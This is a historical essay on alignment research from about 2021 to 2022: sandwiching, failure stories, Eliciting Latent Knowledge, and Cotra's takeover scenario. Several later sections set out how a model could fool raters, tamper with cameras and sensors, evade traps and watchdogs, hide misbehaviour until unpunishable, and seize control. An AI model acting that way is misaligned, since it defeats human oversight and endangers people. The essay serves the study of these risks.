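Cotra called GPT-3 a narrowly superhuman model, meaning that it had the capacity to beat some group of people at a particular task, even if it didn't beat them yet. The group could be the online workers a company hires to rate answers. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is superhuman in a much stronger sense, because it plays better than anyone alive. But Cotra didn't think Go was a good place to practice alignment, since the rules determine exactly who won and training on wins and losses brings out all of the program's skill. She wanted fuzzy tasks such as giving advice, summarizing research or telling stories, where no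 simple rule or automatic score determines what is good.

### What would count as a project

Cotra offered a formula for projects. Researchers choose a useful fuzzy task and look for signs that a current model could do it much better than some reference group of people, given the right training. Then they do three things:

1. They find a way for the reference group to train the model to do the task better than the group can. Ideally, the model does it better than the group could even recognize without help. The method can't rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, because then it might not work for other subjects.
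2. They argue or show that the method would stay affordable. The amount of human work shouldn't grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times as large, or if each task took 10 or 100 times as long to judge.
3. They study how the trained model behaves and remove faults such as lying.

Cotra knew of no paper that had done all three. The summary project came closest, and she thought it had achieved an easier version of the first step.

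Cotra also gave rough tests for what counts as this kind of work. Researchers should start from an existing model with far more than a billion parameters, because a larger model is more likely to know things that people can't easily get out of it. Making a model bigger doesn't count, so training GPT-4 would not have qualified. The work should need human judgments, which mostly rules out self-driving cars, since programmers can score driving by measures like the distance to other cars and the smoothness of the acceleration. The trained model should also be useful. Cotra didn't expect a finished product, but she thought if nobody would want the result, the researchers had probably picked too easy a problem.

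### Sandwiching

Cotra's best-known suggestion is a test she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a model that is more capable than one group of people at a task and less capable than another, then try to help the weaker group reach the judgments the stronger group would make.

In one of her examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short programs that solve puzzles, and its performance becomes the target. Researchers then look for a way for people who can't code to train a model that does equally well. In another, experts in economics or physics set the target for long answers to questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field try to match it. In the third, people fluent in English and French set the target for translation, and people who speak only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match it.

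Suppose experts approve 80 of 100 economics answers from a model they trained, but only 40 from a model that non-experts trained without help. If a new method raises the non-experts' result to 70, it closes three quarters of the gap. Without the experts, nobody could tell whether the extra 30 answers were right or only sounded better.

Cotra expected the help for supervisors to combine several older ideas. Models could explain technical terms to them or find and summarize papers, much as in recursive reward modeling. Many people could each judge a small part of the problem, as in amplification. The model could explain its answers in a way supervisors could understand, an idea she connected with debate and with research on how models work inside. Researchers could also train the supervisors better and learn to separate their good judgments from their mistakes, as the summary project had done.

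The test works only if the experts stay out of the second round of training. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, predicted that many readers would miss this. He wrote that the experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process," and that none of their data should enter it. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed the point more. She had put it most plainly in an appendix to the post, where she warned against building the experts' knowledge into the tools that help the non-experts.

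The condition is easy to break by accident. If researchers try 50 methods and keep the one whose answers the experts like best, the experts have in effect chosen the method, even though none of them trained the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first people to write about AI risk, made a similar point about a draft of the post. He thought the experts could provide a real check as long as researchers didn't make too many attempts. The condition covers the examples and feedback that teach the model the task. It can't cover the text from which GPT-3 first learned, because the model gets its medical knowledge from that text, some of which doctors wrote.

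One commenter pointed out that researchers don't always need two groups. They can take people who could do the task and give them too little time or only some of the facts. They can also measure whether a new tool helps people supervise a model better.

### When nobody can set the target

GPT-3 could give better advice than some people but not better than everyone, which made sandwiching possible. Cotra also considered a model that picks stocks better than any human analyst. She suggested having top hedge fund analysts and ordinary people each train a model, giving both groups the same AI assistants and other help. If the help is good enough, the groups' expertise should hardly matter and the two models should behave alike. But this check could miss a flaw that neither group notices.

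In another of her checks, researchers could compare a model trained on the analysts' judgments with one trained on which stocks actually rose over a year. She also hoped for tools that show why a model makes its choices. People could first try these tools on AlphaGo Zero and see whether professional players learned anything new about Go.

Cotra thought that methods that had worked in several subjects, and for people at several skill levels, would probably keep working as a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Yudkowsky warned against relying on this. An experiment might succeed because the model was still too weak to understand human psychology in detail, because researchers had optimized it only lightly, or because it hadn't changed the world it was working in. He wanted researchers to list such conditions. Cotra's argument seems reasonable for a small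 step past the best experts, but Yudkowsky's conditions matter more for a large step, which sandwiching can't test.

### Why practice on existing models

Engineers usually learn by building prototypes, and Cotra thought alignment researchers should do the same. If they worked hard on current models, they might run into the most serious problems while there was still time to study those problems and the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. She described three ways the work could lower the risk from advanced AI.

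The first is practical knowledge. Any method that relies on human judgments requires deciding whom to hire, how to train them, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Cotra expected people to work most of this out eventually, but thought doing it sooner and better could matter a lot if powerful AI came quickly.

She also thought the world would be safer if people had more helpful AI before the most powerful systems arrived, because they could use it to get trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and help with research, including alignment research.

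Finally, the work might lead to a lasting solution or test one that theorists had proposed, such as amplification. Cotra guessed that this possibility accounted for between a third and three quarters of the work's value. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would find a simple and complete solution in time. He noted that researchers had taken decades to replace one standard component of neural networks with a simpler and better one.

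Cotra compared her proposal with existing kinds of alignment research. Conceptual research, such as Christiano's and MIRI's, uses mathematics and philosophy to look for a complete solution. Few people have the taste it requires, and funders find it hard to tell whether a paper has made progress. Other researchers demonstrated problems in simple games, but solutions found there may not carry over to large models. Mainstream work on making models reliable and understandable used large neural networks, but it paid little attention to models that know more than their supervisors.

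David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought Cotra undervalued small experiments. When a method works on a large model, many things could be responsible, and Krueger said deep learning researchers had often struggled to isolate the cause. He recommended testing an idea in a simple setting first, then on real data. Cotra agreed that this sometimes makes sense, but she thought results from large models were more likely to hold for even more powerful ones.

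She also liked the proposal because many people could do the work. A capable software engineer might retrain for it in 6 to 12 months, and she imagined it taking up a steady 1 or 5 percent of all machine learning activity as the industry grew.

### What the proposal owes to the worry about measurement

The second of Cotra's reasons comes closest to Part I of "What failure looks like." Cotra wrote that if AI were helpful at fuzzy tasks, people who pursue easily measured goals, such as clicks or money, would have less of an advantage over people who pursue goals that are hard to measure, such as scientific research. Christiano had warned in 2019 that machine learning would increase this advantage.

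Cotra accepted hindsight as a check on experiments, but in a footnote she worried about relying on it for training. Much more capable AI systems might tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to see what happened, leaving people unable to tell whether the outcome was acceptable. This is the failure in Christiano's 2018 benchmark, not the one in Part I of his story.

Cotra doesn't mention Christiano's 2019 story, and she probably didn't link to it, since her post wasn't on the forum's list of pages linking to it in June 2025. She says the idea of aligning narrowly superhuman models wasn't original to her, because people at OpenAI and DeepMind had thought along similar lines. She credits discussions with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and thanks both for comments on drafts. The worry about measurement could therefore easily have reached her through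 conversation.

The worry also explains only part of her argument, most of which rests on the general value of practice. She told one critic that she had tried to keep her argument "pretty common sense and atheoretical." The worry doesn't explain why she wrote in 2021 either, since it was already several years old. She said that researchers had no access to models that could beat people at fuzzy tasks until about 2019, and that most alignment agendas had taken shape before then. GPT-3 had come out only in 2020.

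Christiano's personal influence is easier to see than the influence of his story. A commenter who worked at OpenAI said Cotra's proposal was similar to what people there were already doing, "largely thanks to Paul's influence." Cotra thought that if Christiano hadn't led the summary project, nobody would have published human-feedback work of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

### How researchers received it

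LessWrong promoted the post, and Rohin Shah made it the highlight of his *Alignment Newsletter* five days later. He presented the proposal as an answer to the complaint that AI safety researchers can't get feedback on their progress. The research organization Ought commented that it was already doing this kind of work, because it was turning GPT-3 into a research assistant and had to learn how to get specialist help from a general model.

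Cotra had asked other researchers for their views before publishing. Those who worked mainly with large neural networks were the most enthusiastic, and often thought this was the best work they could do. Christiano thought it was among the best kinds of alignment research that many people could join, but that his own theoretical work was a better use of his time. Other theorists were generally less excited.

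### Answers that look good without being good

Wentworth liked the post but thought most projects of this kind would fail. The most likely reason, he said, was that "you get what you can measure," which is the title of Part I of Christiano's story with "can" added. He argued that if people judge a project only by their own feedback, the model will learn to look good to them. He thought such projects would be useless at best but would probably produce the most impressive demonstrations, because investors and engineers are human judges too.

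To illustrate the problem, he described a person who asks an AI to design a fusion power generator. The person may not think to ask whether somebody could turn it into a bomb, and would then approve the design because it does everything they asked for.

Wentworth found sandwiching the most promising part of the post, because experts can expose answers that only look good. But he gave an 80 percent chance that nobody could solve it in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress on alignment. He still thought people should try, since their failures might lead to that progress. His prediction is hard to score because it has no deadline and people could disagree about what counts as major conceptual progress.

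Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. Wentworth thought centuries of ordinary business had already shown that it was hard. In his example, a business owner knows what they want from a contract but doesn't know the law, and a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expected the two to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert. He had seen the same problem between product designers and programmers, and between home buyers and honest mortgage salespeople.

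Shah answered that the owner might do just as well after studying the relevant law for a year. That is impractical in ordinary business, but amplification might achieve something similar by splitting the question among a huge number of AI copies of the owner. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to live. One person could spend years visiting every neighborhood in hundreds of cities, or many copies of that person could each check one feature of one neighborhood and pass their findings to others who compare them.

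Wentworth pointed out that each copy still thinks only briefly, so the plan works only if people can split the problem into small parts. Christiano agreed that this was a hope and that nobody knew whether it would work. He had reason to be careful, since he and Barnes had reported the problem of obfuscated arguments three months earlier.

Another commenter made the familiar reply that checking is often easier than producing. If an AI proposes a room-temperature superconductor, for example, people can test whether the material works. The commenter conceded that biology and social policy were more worrying. Wentworth's objection is strong for subjects like these, where harm may appear late or go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for it.

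### Whether GPT-3 knows the answer

Cotra's question about health advice assumes that GPT-3 contains more medical knowledge than its answers show. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, wasn't sure. GPT-3 might have learned something like a sound model of medicine, along with the mistakes that different kinds of writers make. Training could then get it to give answers based on the medicine rather than the mistakes. Or it might have learned only what people tend to say about illness, without any internal distinction between good and bad advice. People would then have to supply the correct information themselves, and the project would fail. Demski guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

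Demski also questioned the word "narrowly," because GPT-3 seemed to know more than the average person about many subjects. Cotra agreed the name was awkward. She said she was looking for tasks where a model seems to perform badly because people haven't aligned it, not because it lacks the ability.

If doctors train a model and it then gives good advice, a sandwiching test can't fully distinguish whether they taught it to use what it already knew or taught it new medicine. If they taught it new medicine, non-experts could fail to match the doctors' model even with a perfect method, because their starting model lacked that knowledge.

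Yudkowsky thought the deeper problem was that nobody could find the medical knowledge inside GPT-3 or tell the model to use it. He wanted researchers to look for that knowledge directly, and was less hopeful about training the model to give better answers without looking inside it. He saw sandwiching as a separate and interesting problem of how to use a system that searches for convincing answers without letting it fool people. Researchers could build a system that doesn't fool people who are easily fooled, then have people who are harder to fool check the result.

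Cotra had expected a much more negative response from him. He wrote that MIRI might fund a proposal as good as the summary project if Open Philanthropy passed it over. Cotra reworded parts of the draft to put less emphasis on human feedback and leave more room for other approaches.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, would have preferred a more direct goal, such as getting GPT-3 to answer questions truthfully. He feared that people who tried to make a model give good medical advice would spend most of their time on details unrelated to alignment. Cotra replied that a call for honesty would lead researchers to work on falsehoods that people can already spot. Hubinger called this a good point and said he was now more convinced by her proposal, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering. They agreed that the summary project was the right kind of work.

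### Questions on which experts disagree

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought sandwiching suited medicine better than morality. Doctors mostly agree on what good medical advice is, so experts can set a target. But suppose the online workers who train a model mostly oppose abortion and the chosen experts mostly support abortion rights. A method that turned the workers' feedback into the experts' answers would count as a success, but the workers would have good reason to object. If the same method then turned the experts' feedback into support for legalizing infanticide, the experts would object too.

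Wentworth replied that an AI that got stuck on such questions would already have avoided the worst outcomes. He argued that the values that matter most for survival, such as not flooding a building to fill a bucket, are so obvious that people rarely state them. He thought that an AI aligned with a randomly chosen person would probably produce a reasonably good future. Steiner answered that training a language model to discuss morality well wouldn't make a powerful AI safe, and Wentworth agreed.

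Steiner's example shows that a sandwiching test needs experts who disagree with the non-experts because they know more. If the two groups disagree because they want different things, closing the gap between them replaces one group's values with the other's. This limits which questions researchers can use, but leaves many in programming, science and translation.

### Whether this is just product development

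AI companies also want their models to be helpful, so Cotra expected readers to suspect that she was recommending ordinary commercial work. She replied that a company would often improve a product by making the model bigger, would choose the easiest profitable tasks and would use any shortcut that worked for one product. Her projects would keep the model's size fixed, look for difficult tasks and favor methods that work for many subjects. In sandwiching, researchers may not use the best available supervisors, a restriction that would make no sense for a company in a hurry.

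The difference was real, but it made the work less attractive. About 20 months later, a reviewer wrote that many people had been using RLHF to make language models do various things, but there hadn't been much sandwiching work. The reviewer suspected that few researchers wanted to handicap a model to understand it better.

Cotra also considered the objection that impressive results would attract more money to AI and bring dangerous systems sooner. Habryka later made the same objection to RLHF. She estimated that the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about 100 times as much as on the kind of alignment work she proposed. An extra dollar for this work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other AI investment to speed up both by the same proportion. Cotra thought this unlikely but admitted that exciting demonstrations attract investors more than written arguments do.

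Ben Pace, who selected the post for promotion on LessWrong, didn't find this persuasive. He believed people worried about AI risk had sometimes had 100 times the effect one would expect. The calculation also works only if a given percentage gain in alignment work makes up for the same percentage gain in AI as a whole, which may not be true if alignment takes a fixed number of years.

### The treacherous turn

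Cotra said a weakness of her projects was that they weren't designed to find or correct a treacherous turn. Sandwiching wouldn't expose one, because a model could match the experts' target perfectly and still turn on people later. In their defense, she said that only some of the conceptual research aimed at this problem directly, and that nobody knew whether it would succeed. She expected smaller acts of treachery to appear before a catastrophic one, and thought people experienced with large models would be better placed to find and study them. She also believed that much of the danger came from more ordinary failures to give AI the right goal.

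This is a fair defense of the work as one part of a larger effort, but it gives no reason to trust a powerful model that has passed the test. In 2022, Cotra published a long argument that ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching, she said she was still fairly optimistic. Her argument had deliberately assumed naive safety methods, and she thought careful versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling could do significantly better.

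Yudkowsky suggested that some insight into a model's thinking would at least give warnings, though he expected people to ignore them. Shah hoped that if the people giving feedback could see a model's reasoning, they could reward it for reaching the right answer for the right reason. Cotra was wary of this because training a model to look good to tools that reveal its reasoning might teach it to fool them, making the tools another proxy.

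Hubinger considered that risk manageable. He thought the training process was too simple to fool a good overseer, but that it was too late once the model was trying to deceive people's tools. He therefore wanted to use the tools during training to prevent such a model from developing.

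## 2021 and 2022: later failure stories and the worry about models that hide what they know

Christiano's 2019 story had rivals, and AI safety researchers didn't agree on which of them was most likely. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) gives the main results. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, which wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

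- A single hostile AI quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's post.
- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in Part I.
- AI makes a war between people far more destructive.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each scenario and 20 percent for "other scenarios". The averages were between 15 and 18 percent for each scenario and 25 percent for the others. So researchers took the measurement story about as seriously as the other scenarios, but it was not the consensus view. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more. Most people also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to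 6.

The survey probably understates the worry about measurement, because it counted a catastrophe under Part I only if neither of the first two scenarios also happened. Christiano later said he thought bad measurement becomes permanent mainly when AI seizes power. A respondent who shared that view would have had to assign most of the probability of such a catastrophe to other scenarios. The median respondent gave 50 percent to the first three scenarios together.

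Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that researchers should work out the scenarios in more detail. By the time they published in June 2021, two people had started doing so.

### Companies that leave people behind

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) on 31 March. In his main story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and soon the software can do most of the managing. Companies that rely on it close deals faster, and the others fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

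People get so many cheap goods that it is hard to sue the companies for harm. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only keeping it happy. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with some details changed. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being left out, but everyone still dies in both. He blames the pressure to produce more, which pushes events toward the same outcome no matter who takes each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier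 to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. He calls for more research on how many AI systems behave together and on ways for competitors to cooperate, alongside work on the goals of each system.

Christiano objected in the comments that the companies in this story must already be misaligned, meaning that they were trying to do something their owners didn't want. He saw no reason why a company that served its shareholders would care about production for its own sake. If oxygen ran short, AI working for people would try as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories, and an honest automated chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. Christiano agreed that competition makes companies invest heavily, but he thought they could do that and still spend the proceeds on what people want, while giving up very little.

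Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat "almost perfect" as "perfect." His illustration was a number very close to 1, multiplied by itself a million times:

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 4\times10^{-44}.$$

In Critch's scenario, the board tells its automated chief executive to move faster so that the company can keep up. The executive obeys by consulting the board less and making tradeoffs the board would rather avoid. Every other board gives the same instruction, though all would prefer to slow down together. Critch accepted that looking after humans is only a small burden in the long run, but he thought companies with no such concern could win early on, while everything was changing quickly.

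Christiano seems right that the story as Critch first wrote it is partly a measurement-limited failure, because the companies' real objectives are whatever training produced when it rewarded "productive business practices." The version in Critch's reply is harder to dismiss, because obedient executives can still ruin the world if their boards can't agree. Rohin Shah thought that solving either problem would make both men's stories much less plausible. He guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but thought that which problem a person found interesting mattered more.

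### A world with no bad news

A week after Critch, Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), which he had written a few months earlier. The story describes a similar automated economy, but each machine is at fault because it looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight. "Outer" refers to the assumption that the machines learn to pursue exactly what their training rewarded, so the problem is what people chose to reward. Christiano considered this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story.

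At first people can follow what the machines are doing. Then factory designs and investment advice become too complicated to evaluate, and people start to judge them by results. Their bank balances go up, the products sell, and the cities survive in war games. Some of these results turn out to be false, and each time people improve the measurement:

| What goes wrong | What people change | What still goes unpunished |
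|---|---|---|
| A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme | Advisers get a large penalty if anyone later discovers a fraud | Fraud that nobody ever discovers |
| A factory and its auditors agree on false earnings | Training uses the corrected figures, and other auditors check the auditors | False figures that every auditor has reason to leave alone |
| In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and fake the messages coming out of it | People add satellites and hundreds of cameras | Tampering with all the sensors, which machines now build and install |
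| Drones rob and kidnap people, and nobody can trace the owners | New rules and surveillance trace each attack to someone | Attacks that the tracing system, also run by AI, never reports |

These repairs work for a long time. The machines learn that a good result today doesn't count if it will look suspicious next year, so they stop committing the kinds of fraud that people eventually find. People become healthier and richer and move into beautiful new homes. But the machines also learn from the repairs to look further ahead for anything that might produce a complaint, and the most reliable way to prevent complaints is to control the reporting.

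People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger. The warnings are useful for a while, but a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and eventually nobody can tell which are real. Some AI auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a problem that they can't explain in terms people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't work out what they are for.

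In the end the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centers and replace the training data with images of perfect news forever. They kill or stop anyone who tries to interfere. Unlike Part I of the 2019 post, which left out armies, this story describes an armed takeover explicitly, though no report within the story records it.

People can ask the machines for better sensors, but they have to train the machines that design those sensors on something they already measure. To add a new kind of check, somebody has to understand a problem before it shows up in the data, and by this point human understanding is far too slow. The argument is strongest if AI progresses quickly. Christiano's story takes place over about three years, and he thought it would be much less frightening if progress were slower, since people would have time to solve these problems. That December he told Filan that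 it would probably take one to five years to get from AI that doubles what people can produce to AI that makes human labor obsolete.

Christiano deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in this story than he expected, and he didn't present it as his forecast. He thought a real failure would likely be messier, with widespread fraud by AI and people shouting at one another. The story also leaves out the enormous effort people would be putting into alignment by then, with AI's help. It describes what happens if that effort fails, but gives little reason to think it would.

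Christiano wrote that he hadn't chosen a story in which alignment work done in advance was especially valuable. But in the comments he said that if people could build aligned watchdogs, which the story lacked, the watchdogs would explain the risks as well as they could, including how the sensors would be corrupted. Eight months later, he and two coauthors turned a version of this idea into a research problem.

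### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. Like Christiano's 2018 benchmark, the AI uses a predictor to forecast what a camera will show, then takes the actions whose predicted video people would rate best.

The best-scoring plan might protect the diamond. It might also swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture while a thief takes the real one. Either trick would leave people seeing a diamond on the pedestal. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to account for the tampering in its calculations. The researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses but doesn't report. The task is to train the AI to say that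 the diamond is gone.

The owners could install more cameras, as people do in Christiano's story. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible but might stop working against a sufficiently capable AI. They also disliked needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to guard it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers a simple training strategy, in which developers add a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people know the right answers. They hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

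But two very different reporters would pass this training. One, which the researchers call the direct translator, puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so the two give identical answers. After a theft that nobody can see, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it's still there.

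Human mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 easy cases and get 10 of them wrong. The translator would match 990 of the labels and a perfect simulator all 1,000, so training would favor the simulator. The simulator's answers mislead people, as the robot hand's images did.

The researchers then tried to collect harder cases with reliable labels. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then say what really happened. Suppose there are 100 known flaws in the camera's software. The operator uses one of them, and the observer, who thinks of only three others, sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets a bad score. But a reporter could imitate a more careful person who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would pass and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

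AI assistants might teach people that physics through debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling, and Christiano and colleagues generously assumed that all three could work as intended. But they argued that training a large network to make predictions might produce knowledge at a lower cost than any process that people can follow. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost much more to train. Developers with a limited budget could then get a predictor that has learned things their assistants can't work out and explain within that budget. A reporter that imitated well-assisted people would pass every test but fail to report those things.

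They also looked for ways to penalize the simulator directly, for instance by rewarding quick answers. This should favor the translator, which only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning. But the method can fail if a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to take the diamond. The predictor can then predict that people will see a diamond before it can predict whether the diamond will be there, and a reporter rewarded for speed can save time by answering "yes" at that point.

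Each of these counterexamples describes a possible failure that no one had observed. The researchers rejected a strategy once they could think of one plausible case where it would fail, because they wanted a method that would keep working however capable AI became. A strategy rejected by that standard could still work on every model that anyone builds. They conceded that simple training on easy questions might be enough. Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

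According to the report, the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organization, was working on the problem because he had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification and decided that the worst ones would remain even if both methods worked. So the problem grew out of the 2018 plans. But one passage also imagines an AI-built factory in Tanzania that may be making tiny drones to kill everyone and rewrite the world's data centers, which is very close to the ending of the April story. It is hard to tell whether Christiano started from the obstacles or from the failure story, and he may not have separated them.

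The Alignment Research Center then offered money for solutions to the problem, which became known by its initials, ELK. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case. The center had received 197 entries by the end of February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, 32 of them won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. An entry could win by getting around the counterexamples the center had already listed, and the center then looked for new ones.

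One winner, Sam Marks, imagined a thief raising a screen in front of the camera with a picture of the diamond on it. The thief takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. Almost nothing in the room has changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "still there." Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. The center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning, so a truthful reporter's answers would jump too.

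The center was pleased with the entries, but most of them explored ideas it had already considered. EleutherAI, another research organization, later made the problem a project of its own, and its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits the 2021 report with identifying it. That is much better evidence of influence than a passing citation, because EleutherAI took the project's central question from the report.

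### A model that understands its raters

The human simulator in the vault needs no goals and no wish to deceive anyone. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022) describes a model that knowingly exploits its raters. In its scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and finally to earn high rewards on a wide variety of tasks. Many of the rewards come from human ratings, so the training is RLHF on a very large scale.

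Cotra assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce one, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She didn't necessarily believe the first or the last. She wanted to find out what would happen without special efforts to prevent a takeover, so that people could see what those efforts had to achieve.

A model that can do AI research would know that it is an AI in training and would know a lot about the people who rate it. Cotra compares it to a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading and can write what the professor wants to read. She also imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex found out that the Earth goes around the sun, it would get a better rating for keeping quiet.

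Suppose Alex does 1,000 tasks and can earn one point on each. The raters judge 990 of them correctly, but on the other 10 they give the point to a convincing falsehood. Alex would earn 990 points by always being honest, and far fewer by always trying to deceive, because the raters usually catch deception. It would earn all 1,000 by being honest except on the 10 tasks where the raters reward the falsehood. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game," and to an outside observer it looks almost exactly like honesty.

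Magma can hire better raters, ask Alex to explain its choices, or set traps that tempt it to lie, then penalize it if it does. Cotra expected such measures to work well in everyday use and to make Alex safe enough to sell. But they change which lies help Alex without making honesty the better strategy. If Magma sets traps, for example, Alex benefits from learning to recognize them. Even if Magma got rid of all 10 cases, the two strategies would only do equally well.

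The lies do limited damage while Alex is in the laboratory. Then Magma puts perhaps millions of copies to work, and research speeds up so much that people can't follow it, so they have to reward Alex for things like rising profits. Cotra argues that the surest way for Alex to get a high reward forever is then to take control of the rewards and of the people who might change them. If training has given Alex some other goal, taking control would help it pursue that goal too.

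If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance. Christiano made the same point in his later talk on takeover, using the example of an AI that tampers with a server to hide its errors. A penalty might teach the AI to stop tampering, or to tamper only where nobody will ever find out, and he thought it very unclear which it would learn. He also said that if these dangers were real, people would probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance.

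Some people had told Cotra that honesty might be simpler to learn, so training would settle on it even if lying scored slightly better. Richard Ngo had argued similarly with Christiano. Cotra replied that this means betting that training would be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist, yet too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores higher. That is a good reply if lying often raises the score. If it does so in only one of 100,000 tasks, the extra reward is tiny, and it's less obvious that training would ever find the strategy. Her argument shows which behavior would score best, but training doesn't always produce that behavior.

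Cotra left two kinds of safer training out of the scenario because nobody had yet used them to build a leading model. One gives feedback on a model's internal computations as well as on its behavior. The other uses advanced versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling that reliably stop a model from fooling its supervisors. She knew of no strong evidence that this was possible, but she remained fairly optimistic about sandwiching, which she saw as a way to test such methods.

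## 2021 and 2022: funders and laboratories take up the problem

When Cotra proposed work on narrowly superhuman models in March 2021, she wrote that Open Philanthropy wasn't seeking funding applications for it. In October, Open Philanthropy published a call for alignment research that included much of what she had proposed. By the end of 2022, DeepMind, Anthropic, Ought and the new organization Redwood Research had all published work on making AI do what people want, though they gave different reasons for it.

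The field was still tiny. In a question-and-answer session in October 2021, a member of Redwood Research guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe. With so few people, the same names recur as authors, advisers and board members.

### The inadequate feedback problem

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million for projects of up to two years on deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the section explaining the funder's concerns. They feared that AI systems more capable than people would acquire the wrong goals and seek power. Developers might try to prevent this by rewarding AI according to human ratings, but Beckstead and Bergal listed four ways that could fail:

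- **Inadequate human feedback:** People have to rate complex behavior whose consequences are too difficult or time-consuming for them to evaluate.
- **Deceiving human evaluators:** An AI that has learned the wrong goals and understands its raters deliberately does things that look good but aren't.
- **Competent misgeneralization:** An AI gets good feedback and behaves well in training, then skillfully pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation.
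- **Deceptive misgeneralization:** An AI behaves well in training so that people will put it to use, then pursues its real goal.

The first is a measurement-limited failure, and it covers both meanings of scalable oversight. The last is a treacherous turn. Open Philanthropy's draft of the call treated deceiving evaluators as one kind of inadequate feedback, but the published version lists it separately. The two call for somewhat different work, because a better-informed rater may be enough to correct an honest mistake, while an AI that is trying to fool its raters will look for whatever they still miss.

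Open Philanthropy invited proposals in four directions. The first was measuring and forecasting risks, such as AI that exploits flaws in its reward. The second was improving human feedback, and the third was interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. The fourth was building AI that avoids false statements and accurately reports what it believes. This was partly another way to address inadequate feedback, because an honest AI could tell its raters what its actions would lead to.

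Cotra described the second direction, beginning with an AI trained to maximize quarterly profits. Such an AI might steal money, manipulate whoever keeps the records, or capture regulators so that a company can sell shoddy products. Training on human ratings instead would discourage blatant theft, but the AI might still enter into complicated financial contracts that amount to theft. If raters penalized everything they didn't understand, the AI would be much less useful, and companies might choose one trained on profits instead.

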